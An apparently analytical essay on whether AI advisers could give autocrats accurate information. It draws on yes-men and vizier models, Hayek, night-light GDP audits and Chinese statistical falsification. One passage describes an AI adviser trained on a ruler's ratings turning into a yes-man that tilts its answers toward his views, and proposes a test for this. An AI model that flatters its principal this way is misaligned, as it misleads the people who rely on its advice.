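A ruler with accurate information still needs people to act on it. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that "seeing is not enforcing", because the people who carry out a regime's orders can shirk, defect or disobey. A leader might learn from satellites that a province's harvest had failed, but still have to send food relief through the officials who hid the failure.

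Finally, the view requires that people not change their behaviour because they are being watched. Roberts doubts that they will meet this condition. She describes a cycle in which people work out how a government monitors them and avoid it, the government monitors them more, and they adapt again. Harari told SpotMedia that Iran uses facial recognition cameras to punish women who drive without a hijab. Such cameras can count the women who cover their hair on monitored roads, but not those who would do so if nobody were watching.

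In the shopping example, most of the gain would disappear if citizens learned that the government was watching rice sales and hid their hoarding. If the data then looked calm 90 percent of the time under an unpopular ruler, his chance of learning the truth would fall from 73 percent to 19 percent.

How much people adapt depends on what the government does with the data. People will rarely change what they buy because it is counted in an anonymous statistic, but if buying extra rice could bring a visit from the police, they will pay cash or have a relative buy it. A ruler therefore learns most from records that he never uses to punish anyone. He could promise not to use them that way, but citizens who are afraid to answer a survey honestly have little reason to believe him.

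## The view that the ruler, not the data, is the obstacle

Even if satellites, purchase records and honest inspectors gave a regime an accurate picture of the country, the ruler could still decide badly. The people around him may have reasons to withhold this information from him, and he may have reasons to choose such people. Some economists also argue that much of what a planner needs to know never becomes data, even if everyone is honest.

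### Why advisers repeat the ruler's opinion

Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed that subordinates can become yes-men even when the boss wants the truth. As Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the model, a boss has a rough estimate of some number, and an employee can get a better one by working hard. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the employee only by comparing the two estimates.

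Suppose a ruler asks an economist how much a tax cut added to growth, and no later event will reveal the answer. He guesses 3 percentage points. Paying her more the closer she comes to his guess makes some sense, since both are estimating the same number and careless work would usually land further away. If she has no idea what he thinks, her best guess at his number is her own finding, say 1 point, so she reports that. If she has heard him boast about 3 points, she earns more by reporting something nearer 3. He will take her report as independent support for his guess, although it is partly based on that guess.

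A boss could stop paying workers to agree, and Prendergast shows that firms may do better without such incentives because their workers stay honest, although the workers then have less reason to make an effort. In a comment on Prendergast's article, Block (2001) argues that the real problem lies in government, because a company full of yes-men loses money and tends to go bankrupt, while a ministry full of them can carry on for years.

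An AI adviser has no bonus to earn by agreeing with the ruler. If engineers fit a model to past rainfall and test it against next month's rain, the ruler's opinion doesn't affect the result. But developers also train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. When nobody can check an answer, raters can only compare it with their own opinions, as Prendergast's boss does when he judges his employee. A ruler who rates his AI adviser's answers on the tax cut could turn it into a yes-man without meaning to. The adviser's operators might do so deliberately, because their jobs depend on pleasing him.

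Flattery is easier to detect in a machine than in a minister. The ruler can ask two fresh copies of the system the same question about a tax cut, telling one that he believes in the cut and the other that he doubts it. Any consistent difference between the answers measures how far the system shifts them towards his view. The same test wouldn't work on a minister, who would remember the first conversation. It works on a machine only if the ruler wants to know the result and the operators don't recognise it as a test.

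### Why a ruler may fear a competent adviser

Unlike the employee in Prendergast's model, a dictator's adviser may help to overthrow his boss. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models a ruler who may prefer a loyal vizier, or chief minister, to a competent one. Gehlbach calls it the first model of this trade-off in an autocracy. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two economists calls it a "toy model", useful for illustrating events but not for precise forecasts.

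A later paper, Egorov and Sonin's *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2023), contains a simpler version. In any period the ruler is vulnerable with probability *q*, and if he is, he must take strong and costly measures or fall. He can't tell whether he is vulnerable, so he relies on his vizier, who always notices a real danger. When the ruler is safe, the vizier recognises this with probability *θ*, which measures his competence, and otherwise sees a danger that isn't there.

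When the vizier sees danger, he can warn the ruler and collect his wage, *w*. He can also betray him by saying that all is well. If the ruler then falls, the challenger gives the vizier a reward, *R*. If the ruler was safe after all, he survives and imposes a punishment, *π*. Betrayal pays when

*R* > *w* + (1 − *θ*) × ((1 − *q*) / *q*) × (*w* + *π*).

The table applies this to a ruler who is vulnerable 20 percent of the time, with a wage of 1 and a punishment of 4.

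| Vizier's competence | How often he sees danger | Chance that the danger is real | Reward above which he betrays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20% | 100% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 28% | 71% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 33% | 11 |

The perfectly competent vizier is the most dangerous because he knows exactly when betrayal will succeed. Punishment doesn't deter him, since he will never suffer it. If a vizier with a competence of 0.5 betrayed the ruler whenever he saw danger, the ruler would actually be safe two times out of three, so only a very large reward tempts him. But this vizier also sees danger three times as often as it exists, and the ruler takes strong measures each time. A ruler therefore picks a more competent vizier when those measures are a heavy burden, and a less competent one when he has more to lose by losing power. Egorov and Sonin add that a council of advisers would not change the main result,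 although its members would have to coordinate their betrayal.

No challenger can reward an AI adviser, so *R* is zero and the ruler could have a perfectly competent adviser that never betrays him. But if an official runs the system and sees its warnings first, he knows as much as the perfect vizier. Accurate advice can thus make a loyal but mediocre official dangerous. In the example, an official with a competence of 0.5 would betray the ruler only for a reward above 11 without the system, but for any reward above 1 with it.

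The ruler could read the output alone, but he would struggle to tell whether an engineer had altered the system. He could also commission a second system from a separate team, so plotters would have to corrupt both. Either way, the risk of betrayal has moved from the adviser to the people who build, tune and run the AI. He may have far fewer people to watch, though the loyalty of each matters more.

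### How repression makes loyalty more valuable

The 2023 paper adds a history of repression to this choice. A ruler who represses the opposition is less likely to face a challenge in the next period, but he also gains a reputation for ruthlessness. Anyone who overthrows him will fear his return and so has good reason to repress him. Because losing power is now more dangerous for him, he puts more weight on loyalty and appoints less competent advisers. Egorov and Sonin call the result "degenerate autocracy".

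Mild rule can also sustain itself in the model. If winners spare losers, a fallen ruler may return to office, so he has less to fear from losing power and can risk appointing able advisers. In nineteenth-century Mexico, 17 of 54 leaders held office more than once, and General Santa Anna returned at least five times. But if every ruler expects his successor to repress him whatever he does, he gains nothing from restraint. This repressive pattern is always possible in the model, while the mild one is possible only under certain conditions and is harder to sustain when repression is effective.

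Egorov and Sonin cite several empirical studies that support the trade-off between loyalty and competence. They also acknowledge exceptions, such as the technocratic reforms of the Spanish dictator Francisco Franco in the late 1950s. In their model, a less competent vizier errs only by raising false alarms, which waste the ruler's money but make him less likely to fall in that period. The model therefore explains a needless crackdown better than an invasion that fails because the planners underestimated the enemy.

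AI could affect this cycle by making repression more effective, for example through better surveillance. The model predicts that rulers will then choose less competent subordinates, except where they never repress. A government that bought both an AI adviser and a network of AI cameras might therefore staff the adviser's office with loyalists who can't tell when its data are false. If the ruler could run the adviser without such people, the stakes would no longer affect the quality of his advice. No existing system comes close, since people still have to supply its data, maintain it and decide what it may answer.

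### Knowledge that never becomes data

In these models, somebody knows the answer or could find it, and the difficulty is getting that person to report it. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), arguing against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, described a problem that would remain even if nobody lied. A single authority directing the whole economy according to one plan would need knowledge that exists only as scattered fragments in the minds of millions of people.

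Hayek had in mind "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. An estate agent knows of opportunities that may be gone next week. Statistics can't convey such knowledge because they lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details that may determine the right decision.

In the earlier grain example, an honest village head could accurately report 1,000 tonnes. The figure would not show that a fifth of the grain lay under a leaking roof, or that a neighbour had a dry barn to spare. He could add both facts to his report, but he might not think of them until it rained. Some knowledge is also tacit, which means people use it but cannot put it into words. For example, a miller may know by touch that grain is too damp to store.

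Hayek's solution was to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who could learn from prices what he needed to know about everyone else. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers all over the world use less tin, and hardly any of them need to know why. The price is useful because each buyer and seller has acted on private knowledge. Without their trades, a planner would have no such price to collect.

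### Planning with big data

In November 2016 Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, predicted that the planned economy would grow over the next three decades. With enough data, he said, "we may be able to find the invisible hand of the market". According to the fuller text in Public Discourse (2021), he added that this would not be Soviet-style planning.

Chinese academics developed similar ideas. Wang and Li (2017), in *Big Data, Platform Economy and Market Competition*, proposed a "plan-oriented market economy". In a passage that Boing Boing (2017) quotes, they argue that big data removes the technical obstacle to serving unusual tastes, so planners could match production to individual preferences. Wang and Yu (2020), of China's State Information Center, set out principles for a "National Economic Brain", with the more modest aim of using big data to monitor and forecast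 the economy.

Alibaba's records are informative because customers spend their own money and sellers choose their own prices. This is a difficulty for Ma's prediction, because a plan that replaced this trade would cut off the data it relied on. A government avoids this problem if it keeps its markets and uses the data to forecast them, as Wang and Yu propose.

The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde's *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (2020) raises three objections to planning by machine learning, one of which is a shortage of data. The United States had only 292 quarters of reliable figures for output, consumption and investment from 1947 to 2019, while his rule of thumb for training a complex network was about 10 million labelled examples. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also thinks that planners can't collect enough data for accurate predictions, according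 to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025). This objection has weakened since 2020 because a language model can apply what it has learned from other text to a problem with few examples, though it still can't add to the historical data.

Another objection, known as the Lucas critique after the economist Robert Lucas, is that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so patterns from the old policy may mislead. An airline can learn from past sales how many passengers will pay for business class. But if it changes its rules for free upgrades, some passengers will gamble on an upgrade instead, and the old sales data don't show how many.

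Fernández-Villaverde considers incentives the most serious barrier. His example is his own department at the University of Pennsylvania, which assigns courses to about 32 professors each year. Finding the best timetable takes a couple of hours with a spreadsheet, but the professors have no reason to state their preferences truthfully. He might not mind teaching a large class on a new subject, but he gets nothing extra for it, so he asks for a small class on an old one.

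The department could instead ask each professor to name a price for every course. A professor who believed that colleagues disliked large classes would demand more for teaching one. Professors might even feign dislikes from the day they were hired, knowing that colleagues would later draw conclusions from their behaviour. More data on that behaviour wouldn't help, because it would be part of the deception. Fernández-Villaverde concedes that a well-designed system might produce honest answers, but he doubts that it would work for problems much larger than a course timetable.

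People who know how a planner will use their data have a reason to distort it even in a free country, and even if they don't fear the police, as in this example. A centralized regime adds fear as a second reason. The problem is smaller for choices that cost money, such as the rice purchases in the earlier example.

### Whether AI weakens Hayek's argument

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the most developed case against Hayek in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They argue that AI can turn local and tacit knowledge into something a headquarters can store and copy, for example by learning from recordings of skilled workers. AI also lets the headquarters process far more information. A distant executive with detailed sales data may now know more about a shop's customers than the shopkeeper does.

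Their model compares control by a headquarters with control by *N* local managers. The headquarters can process information about only *K* of the managers' operations. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort by *λ*, and *α* is the share of the uncoordinated value that a manager could achieve alone. If the managers are alike and their knowledge is transferable, central control is certain to be more efficient when

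*λ* > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1)).

If there are 100 branches, *α* is 0.2 and the headquarters can process only 25 of the branches, coordination must make a manager's effort at least 4.8 times as valuable to guarantee that central control is better. If AI lets the headquarters process all 100, a factor of just over 1.2 is enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their evidence mainly from business. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. They accept that some decisions will stay local, especially those that depend on rare situations or on signals that only someone present can perceive, but they expect such cases to become fewer as AI improves.

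The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that the same technology could also move power away from the center. Headquarters have tacit knowledge too, he argues, for instance in marketing and supply chains, and AI could give it to a local restaurant owner. He also questions whether a model of a firm supports conclusions about command economies.

The model's most important omission, for a centralized regime, is lying. In the model, knowledge either can or can't move to headquarters, and no manager sends a false version. Mrs. Fields could rely on the sales records from its tills because customers had paid for the cookies, whereas a ministry that sets grain quotas gets its figures from officials whose careers depend on them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore weaken Hayek's claim that a centre can't gather or process local knowledge, but they don't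 answer Fernández-Villaverde's point about incentives.

How much Hayek's objection matters depends on what the regime wants from its adviser. Identifying which province needs food relief takes much less local knowledge than deciding what every farm should grow. Most centralized regimes have markets, so an adviser can learn from prices without having to replace them. The objection is strongest where the state itself fixes prices or quantities.

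### The facts in dispute

Farrell's pessimism depends on how large the falsehoods are and how unevenly officials exaggerate. A separate question is whether a model can learn how much each official exaggerates if it has no trustworthy figures to train on.

Rulers can bypass officials only if sensors and records of behaviour stay accurate once people know how the state uses them. Language models raise a different issue, because they learn both from text that censors and propagandists have shaped and from text that censors and propagandists could not reach. The balance between the two in the models' answers will affect what a ruler can learn from them about his own country.

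Favourable answers to all of these questions would still not show whether rulers act on accurate advice. If they usually do, bad data is the main obstacle, and improving it can help a government a lot. If they ignore unwelcome advice or replace the people who supply it, a more accurate adviser will change few decisions.

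## How false official statistics are, and where the falsehood sits

The best-known attempt to measure how much governments exaggerate economic growth compares their figures with satellite records of light at night. People use more light as they build homes, roads and factories, and a ministry can't alter the satellite records. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Journal of Political Economy, 2022), Luis Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so they would typically report growth of 3 percent as about 4 percent.

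The 35 percent overstatement applies to the growth rate, not the size of the economy, but the error compounds. An economy that grew by 3 percent a year for 20 years would end up 81 percent larger. If the government reported 4.05 percent growth every year, the official figures would show it as 121 percent larger.

### How the night-lights audit works

The light data come from American military weather satellites, which photographed each place between about 20:30 and 22:00 local time. Researchers remove cloudy days and short-lived lights, then average a year's images and give each cell of roughly one square kilometre a brightness from 0 to 63 (Chan, Frey and colleagues, 2019, *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting*, which uses the same images). A country's score is the average of its cells.

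Martinez combined these scores with the World Bank's figures for gross domestic product (GDP) in 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. Governments supply those figures. He also used an index of political freedom from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties.

A 10 percent increase in light doesn't mean a 10 percent increase in output. The link between them is an elasticity, the percentage change in GDP that accompanies a 1 percent change in light. In simplified form, the equation is

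ln(*GDP*) = *β* ln(*L*) + *γ*(*A* × ln(*L*)) + *φA* + country effect + year effect + error.

*L* is light, and *A* measures how autocratic the country is, starting from 0 for the freest. The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, such as a farming country always being dim. The year effect removes changes that affect every country at once, such as a new satellite or a world recession. The term *φA* allows for autocracies reporting a higher or lower GDP for reasons unrelated to light.

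The elasticity is *β* in the freest countries and *β* + *γA* in the others. If every government reported honestly and light followed output equally closely everywhere, *γ* would be zero. Martinez finds that *γ* is positive, so the same increase in light comes with more reported growth in an autocracy than in a democracy.

If the elasticity is 0.3 in a free country and 0.405 in an autocracy, and light grows by 10 percent in both, the free country reports growth of 3 percent and the autocracy 4.05 percent. If equal light means equal output, the autocracy has overstated its growth by 35 percent, which is also the extra elasticity divided by the basic one (0.105 / 0.3).

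Martinez uses democracies as the baseline because their press, courts and opposition parties make falsification riskier. He doesn't assume that elected politicians are more honest, since they also gain from good economic news. If democracies also exaggerate, the 35 percent figure measures only how much more autocracies exaggerate.

### Where the exaggeration is largest

An earlier draft by Martinez (2017), *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, covers 179 countries up to 2008. In that sample, the overstatement is larger in years of weak growth and in the year before an election. It is also larger in countries with no elected legislature, no constitutional court, or a central bank that doesn't control monetary policy.

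Foreign aid provides an especially useful test because some governments could lose it by exaggerating their national income. The International Development Association, part of the World Bank, gives grants and low-interest loans to countries whose national income is below a threshold. Among countries that were initially eligible, Martinez finds the extra overstatement in autocracies only after they have passed the threshold, when exaggeration no longer puts this aid at risk.

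The overstatement also depends on whether anyone outside the government can check a figure. Martinez finds it in investment and government spending, which rely on the government's own accounts. He doesn't find it in exports or imports, which trading partners record too, or in private consumption, which researchers can check with household surveys.

Even with these patterns, the false figures are hard to identify. Publicly available measures of corruption and transparency don't explain the overstatement, and it remains after governments revise their GDP figures. Martinez finds no overstatement in countries that have joined an International Monetary Fund data standard for governments that want to borrow on international markets. This may be because the standard keeps governments honest or because honest governments are more willing to join.

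### Why an uneven error does more damage

An AI adviser can still rank provinces correctly if they all exaggerate by the same proportion, and it can still detect a slump if the exaggeration is the same every year. Suppose true growth falls from 4 percent to 1 percent. If officials always overstate growth by 35 percent, reported growth falls from 5.4 to 1.35 percent, which is also a drop of three-quarters. But if they exaggerate more in bad years, when the ruler most needs a warning, the slump looks smaller than it is. For example, if they add 10 percent in the good year and 150 percent in the bad one, reported growth falls from 4.4 to 2.5 percent, a drop of less than half.

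An uneven error can also make the wrong policy look best. Suppose a government can spend 100 million on either public works or export promotion. Public works would add 80 million to output, and export promotion would add 90 million. If officials overstate the results of public works by 35 percent, they report 108 million. The export figure stays at 90 million because foreign customs offices record the same goods. A model trained on the reported results would recommend public works.

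A model could draw a similarly false lesson about aid. If governments start to exaggerate growth when they lose aid, reported growth may stay steady while true growth falls, and losing aid will look harmless. Martinez finds that correcting the GDP figures changes the estimated effect of aid on income.

False growth figures also distort comparisons between countries. According to the official figures, 11 of the 20 fastest-growing economies between 1992 and 2008 were countries that Freedom House rated "not free", and only four were rated "free". After Martinez's correction, nine were free. Estonia, Latvia, South Korea, Cape Verde and the Dominican Republic entered the top 20, and Bhutan, Laos, Sudan, Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates dropped out. An AI adviser that used the uncorrected list to look for successful policies to copy would start with the wrong countries.

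### How far to trust the lights

Martinez tested several explanations other than lying for why autocracies report more growth for the same light, and none accounted for the result. These included growth in industries that use little light at night, and differences in the expansion of electricity networks, urbanisation, initial income and the skill of statistical offices. Changes of satellite didn't account for it either, nor did the brightness limit of 63, above which a city centre can't appear any brighter.

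The timing also supports his interpretation, since an economy doesn't suddenly change its mix of farms and factories in the year before an election. Government spending does change before elections, though, and if autocracies raise public salaries more than democracies do, their GDP will really rise with little extra light, making accurate figures look inflated.

Chan and colleagues raise the more general problem that the relation between light and GDP varies from country to country, for reasons that include latitude, access to electricity and how people use it at night. Martinez's equation gives two countries with the same freedom score the same elasticity. Chan and colleagues estimate a separate elasticity for each country and report that this produces much more conservative estimates of manipulation.

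Martinez may count honest differences between countries as exaggeration. The method used by Chan and colleagues has the opposite weakness. If a government overstates its growth by 35 percent every year, its elasticity will be 35 percent higher, and the method will treat this as a normal feature of the country.

The 35 percent figure is less certain than the pattern. An earlier draft of Martinez's paper put the overstatement in the most autocratic regimes at 15 to 30 percent. An automated replication on the page *Martinez (2022)* produced 0.0216 for one of the main coefficients, compared with 0.022 in the article. This confirms that part of the calculation, but it can't show whether manipulation caused the result.

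We can also learn little about any one country from an average. If half of all autocracies reported honestly and the other half overstated growth by 70 percent, the average overstatement would still be 35 percent. Dividing one country's official growth by 1.35 could therefore make an honest figure less accurate.

The gap between light and GDP also doesn't show whether the ruler himself is deceived. A finance minister might publish an inflated figure for voters and foreign lenders but give the ruler an accurate one. An AI adviser with access to the accurate figure would avoid the error. The problem is harder when officials lie to their superiors, as in the earlier grain example. Martinez suspects that the inflation of growth figures by lower-level officials is mainly a Chinese problem, although he cites research showing that public employees in developing countries mislead their governments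 about the services they provide.

### Manipulation in democracies

Elected governments manipulate statistics too. In data on 132 countries, Chan and colleagues found that when a government overstated growth by 1 percent, the share of people intending to vote for it later rose by about 0.5 percent. They found this pattern only in democracies. This pattern doesn't prove that the false figures won votes, because real growth that satellites missed would look like overstatement and would also please voters.

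The cases of Greece and Argentina are clearer. Greece first reported that its public debt at the end of 2009 was 115 percent of GDP, then revised that figure to 127 percent. By the end of 2010, the debt had reached 145 percent. The director general of the European Union's statistical office said that officials had deliberately falsified the Greek figures. Argentina's national statistics institute reported inflation of about 10 percent in 2011, while independent sources put it at 25 percent or more.

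Argentina's government fined economists who published their own inflation estimates, but opposition members of Congress then released the estimates. An AI adviser to the government could have compared the official rate with those estimates or with shops' online prices. In a centralized regime, an economist who disputes an official figure takes a greater risk. In 2024 the Chinese economist Gao Shanwen said that growth was around 2 percent, when the official figure was 5 percent. He then disappeared from public view for months, according to Il Post's *Quanto fidarsi, e non fidarsi, dei dati economici della Cina* (2026).

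### China's local figures

Chinese leaders have long known that local officials exaggerate. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then party secretary of Liaoning province and later premier, called the country's GDP figures "man-made". According to a leaked American diplomatic cable, he preferred data on electricity use, rail freight and bank lending.

The political scientist Jeremy Wallace, who later co-wrote *Spirals of Delusion*, checked official GDP figures against electricity use. Electricity use normally rises with output, but local leaders have less reason to falsify it because their superiors pay less attention to it. In *Nighttime Lights and More* (2014), Wallace described jumps in local Chinese GDP that no real economic change could explain. He also found preliminary evidence that dictatorships report a higher GDP per person than democracies that use the same amount of electricity.

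Wallace (2016) showed that the gap between GDP growth and electricity growth in Chinese provinces widens in years when the provincial leadership changes. Because those years matter for officials' careers, the pattern suggests that politics influences the figures. A shift from factories to service businesses, which use less power, can also widen the gap, but it is unlikely to follow the timing of leadership changes.

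In 2012 China's National Bureau of Statistics tried to remove local governments from the reporting chain. About 700,000 of the larger firms began entering their figures in an online system that sent them directly to the bureau, so county offices could no longer alter them along the way.

However, local officials still controlled permits, land and subsidies, so they could pressure the firms. In 2013 the bureau exposed a case in Henglan, a town in Guangdong province. According to the online system, 71 firms there had produced goods worth 8.51 billion yuan the previous year, but the true figure was 2.22 billion. The bureau accused a town government office of making up the figures. A model given this data would have received 71 separate reports of strong growth, with no indication that they came from one office.

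More local governments confessed in January 2018. Caixin's *Officials Come Clean About Cooking the Books* (2018) reported that Baotou, an industrial city in northern China, was the third local government that month to be scrutinized for false data. The cases involved inflated figures for tax and other revenue, industrial output and GDP. The central government had pressed officials to admit exaggerating figures to advance their careers, according to Caixin's *Fudged Numbers Revealed as Officials' Performance Redefined* (2018).

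Even when officials admit that a figure was false, their correction can be biased. Caixin reported one theory that a local government with lower revenue has a better case for money from Beijing. An official who once gained from a high figure might therefore gain from replacing it with one that is too low. A model that treated the corrected figures as true would learn the new error.

### Whether national growth is overstated

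False local figures don't necessarily make China's national growth figure false, because the National Bureau of Statistics has adjusted the local data before calculating national GDP. If the provinces overstate their output and the bureau subtracts the right amount, the national total will be accurate.

Chen, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, using value-added tax records to re-estimate firms' output. They found that the bureau's adjustments, which averaged about 5 percent of GDP, were roughly right until 2007 or 2008. Local exaggeration then grew, but the bureau didn't increase its adjustments to match. Most of the difference between local and national figures was in industrial output and investment. Martinez, using a different method and data from many countries, also finds that investment is overstated.

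Martinez's draft suggests a large error at the national level. China's economy was more than 3.3 times as large in 2008 as in 1992 according to official figures, but about 2.5 times as large after his correction.

Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017) also used night lights, but their results are consistent with Chinese growth being higher than the government reported. Martinez used light to compare China with other countries, whereas Clark and colleagues used it to decide how much weight to give indicators of China's own economy, such as electricity, freight and bank loans.

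Nakamura, Steinsson and Liu (2016) studied what Chinese households bought. As families become richer, they spend a smaller share of their money on basic foods such as grain, so changes in that share can show how fast living standards are rising. They concluded that official statistics understated growth in the 1990s and overstated it in the 2000s, which made the economy look steadier than it was. An adviser trained on these figures would probably underestimate future swings in growth.

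Suspicion of the central government has increased as growth has slowed. Il Post observes that Beijing announces a precise growth target each year and always reaches it. Officials could achieve this by adjusting the results, but also by borrowing and building more. Il Post adds that the alternative estimates may not be reliable either, since no outside economist has all the data needed to measure the whole economy.

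### A false figure with real payments

In June 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's anti-corruption agency publicised three cases in which local governments had falsified their achievements. In the largest, Nanning, the capital of the Guangxi region, had inflated its 2024 revenue by 2.83 billion yuan, or about $417 million. Wei (2026) explains in *Just how far are China's local officials going* how the city did it:

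1. The city had given 15 plots of land to three state-owned companies for free. It now assigned each plot a value, from 840,000 yuan to 500 million yuan.
2. The companies paid "land allocation fees" to the city's finance department.
3. The department recorded the fees as revenue.
4. It then returned the money to the companies as compensation for expropriated land.

The city used one plot up to 18 times. If each round had involved 100 million yuan, the same cash could have produced 1.8 billion yuan of revenue.

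Unlike the invented harvest in the grain example, Nanning's false revenue involved real payments. The companies paid the finance department, and each transaction left a genuine record. An AI adviser that checked the city's revenue report against incoming payments would have found that they matched, and would have overestimated the city's revenue by 2.83 billion yuan.

The same records could have exposed the scheme. A model that also had the department's outgoing payments could look for money that returned to the company it came from, and a land register would show that one plot kept reappearing. But the refunds were labeled as compensation for land, which is plausible because cities do pay it. Officials could also make the money harder to trace by passing it through more companies.

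The other two cases involved borrowing. Officials in Jiuquan, in Gansu province, described a landscaping project as flood control and water pollution work to get 55.95 million yuan from special government bonds. Officials in Zhejiang province used false contracts and inflated collateral to borrow the equivalent of more than €90 million, according to Il Post. A model that classified public spending by project label would have counted Jiuquan's landscaping as flood control.

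State companies use similar methods. *反腐倡廉每季要学学习材料* (2026), an anti-corruption study guide from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, reprints a party notice about Liu Xuewu, the general manager of a state transport group in Inner Mongolia. To increase the group's reported revenue, from 2019 he had its subsidiaries lend money and disguise the loans as purchases and sales of coal. He continued after auditors objected. Contracts and payments for such deals would suggest a busy coal trade.

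The notice also describes a district leader in Panzhihua, Sichuan, who organised dozens of events to attract investors. The events produced agreements worth several billion yuan, but less than 7 percent of the promised investment arrived. Although the agreements were real documents, a forecast of investment based on them would have been far too high.

Nanning's scheme was part of a wider practice. Trivium China's *Cooking the books* (2026) reports that national auditors found that 21 provinces and municipalities had together inflated their revenue by 60 billion yuan in 2025. They too had sent money to public bodies and state-owned companies and taken it back as revenue. The auditors also found that 17 counties had exaggerated the expected income of infrastructure projects to qualify for bonds. Six percent of the local government borrowing companies they examined had only pretended to clear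 their debts, some by deleting the records from the official monitoring system.

Local officials have strong reasons to take part. Their superiors judge them partly on revenue growth and the ratio of debt to revenue, and counties and townships often have to reach a revenue target before they receive subsidies. Caixin's *Nanning Inflated Fiscal Revenue by $417 Million Through Land-Fee Scheme* (2026) points out that a long property slump has also reduced cities' income from land. A city that reported its revenue honestly could therefore lose money, and its leaders could miss out on promotion.

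The central government's auditors discover some of these schemes, so they can find information that the official statistics hide. But Trivium China notes that the auditors have reported the same practices for several years, and that the practices continue because the incentives haven't changed.

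## Whether a model can recover the truth from falsified reports

Auditors correct the false figures they find, but an AI adviser also receives many that nobody has checked. To recover the truth from those, it has to work out how much each official exaggerated. A simple equation shows why this is hard:

*R* = *T* + *B* + *ε*

*R* is the reported figure and *T* is the true one. *B* is the bias, the amount the official adds on purpose, and *ε* is noise, honest mistakes that average out to zero.

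Suppose engineers train a model to predict reported growth from electricity use, rainfall and other inputs, *X*. Training makes the average squared gap between the predictions and the reports as small as possible. For counties with the same inputs, the prediction that achieves this is the average of their reports. With enough data, a flexible model therefore converges on

E[*R* | *X*] = E[*T* | *X*] + E[*B* | *X*],

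which is the expected truth plus the expected bias.

Suppose three similar counties grew by 2, 3 and 4 percent, but officials in each added a point, so the reports read 3, 4 and 5. If a model predicts the true average of 3 percent, its squared errors against the reports are 0, 1 and 4, which total 5. If it predicts 4 percent, they total 2. Training on these reports therefore pushes the model toward 4 percent and away from the true average.

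More data narrows the model's margin of error without making its estimate more accurate. If the noise in each report is typically 2 points, the average of 100 reports will probably lie within 0.4 points of the padded figure of 4 percent, and the average of 10,000 will probably lie within 0.04 points of it, even though the true figure is 3 percent.

The model also learns the timing of officials' lies as if it were a pattern in the economy. If officials inflate growth figures more in years when leaders are up for promotion, the model will predict faster growth in those years.

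### Undoing a known rule

Officials rarely add the same amount every time. Suppose the growth target is 6 percent, and officials who miss it hide 80 percent of the shortfall. A county that grew by 1 percent is 5 points short, so its officials add 4 points and report 5 percent. In general, for any county below the target,

*R* = *T* + 0.8 × (6 − *T*) = 0.2*T* + 4.8.

A county that grew by 5 percent reports 5.8 percent. The two counties' true growth rates are 4 points apart, but their reported rates differ by only 0.8 points.

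An adviser that knows the rule can reverse it by subtracting 4.8 from the report and multiplying by five. A report of 5.0 percent then gives the correct answer of 1 percent. But the multiplication also enlarges honest mistakes. If a clerk's error turns the 5.0 into 5.5, the adviser will infer growth of 3.5 percent, so a mistake of 0.5 points has become one of 2.5 points. The more of the shortfall officials hide, the worse this gets:

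| Share of the shortfall hidden | Report if growth is 1% | Report if growth is 5% | Error caused by 0.5 points of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 5% | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 3.5% | 5.5% | 1 point |
| 80% | 5% | 5.8% | 2.5 points |
| 95% | 5.75% | 5.95% | 10 points |
| 100% | 6% | 6% | No recovery possible |

In the last row, every county reports 6 percent. No algorithm can recover the true figures from those reports, because the reports would be the same whatever the true figures were.

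A constant bias does much less harm. If both counties added 2 points, they would report 3 and 7 percent, and noise of 0.5 points would almost never reverse their order. Under the 80 percent rule, the same noise puts the slower county ahead about 13 percent of the time.

In practice, an adviser has to guess the rule officials use to falsify their reports. If it assumes that they hide 70 percent of the shortfall when they really hide 80, it will read a report of 5.0 percent growth as 2.7 percent, when actual growth was 1 percent. It can't determine the rule from the reports alone, because a county that grew by 5 percent and reported honestly would submit the same figure.

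### What makes correction possible

The adviser needs information from outside the reports. The most direct kind is a set of audited cases, in which inspectors have established the true figure. Without noise, two audited counties would reveal the 80 percent rule, because two points determine a line.

Noise makes this much harder. Suppose inspectors audit 50 counties whose true growth typically varies by 2 points, and the reports contain noise of 0.5 points. The adviser could then estimate the 0.2 in the formula only to within about 0.07, so the correct multiplier could be anywhere between 4 and 8.

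The inspectors must also choose the counties at random. If they visit only those that look suspicious, the adviser will overestimate how much officials lie and adjust honest reports downwards. And an inspector who depends on the county for promotion or hospitality may just confirm its figure.

An independent signal can help even if it is imprecise. Suppose a satellite estimate of growth is typically off by 1.5 points, and an estimate from reversing the 80 percent rule is off by 2.5. If their errors are unrelated, the best weighted average of the two is off by about 1.3 points. Adding the officials' reports to the satellite estimate therefore reduces the typical error by only about 0.2 points.

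Chinese statisticians already use second sources. Chen Yunlong (2026) describes how the National Bureau of Statistics' team in Jiangsu province compares household survey answers with medical insurance records, and shares satellite images with a provincial mapping institute. The state holds all these records, but a household that understated its income in a survey would have had to plan ahead to make its insurance record match.

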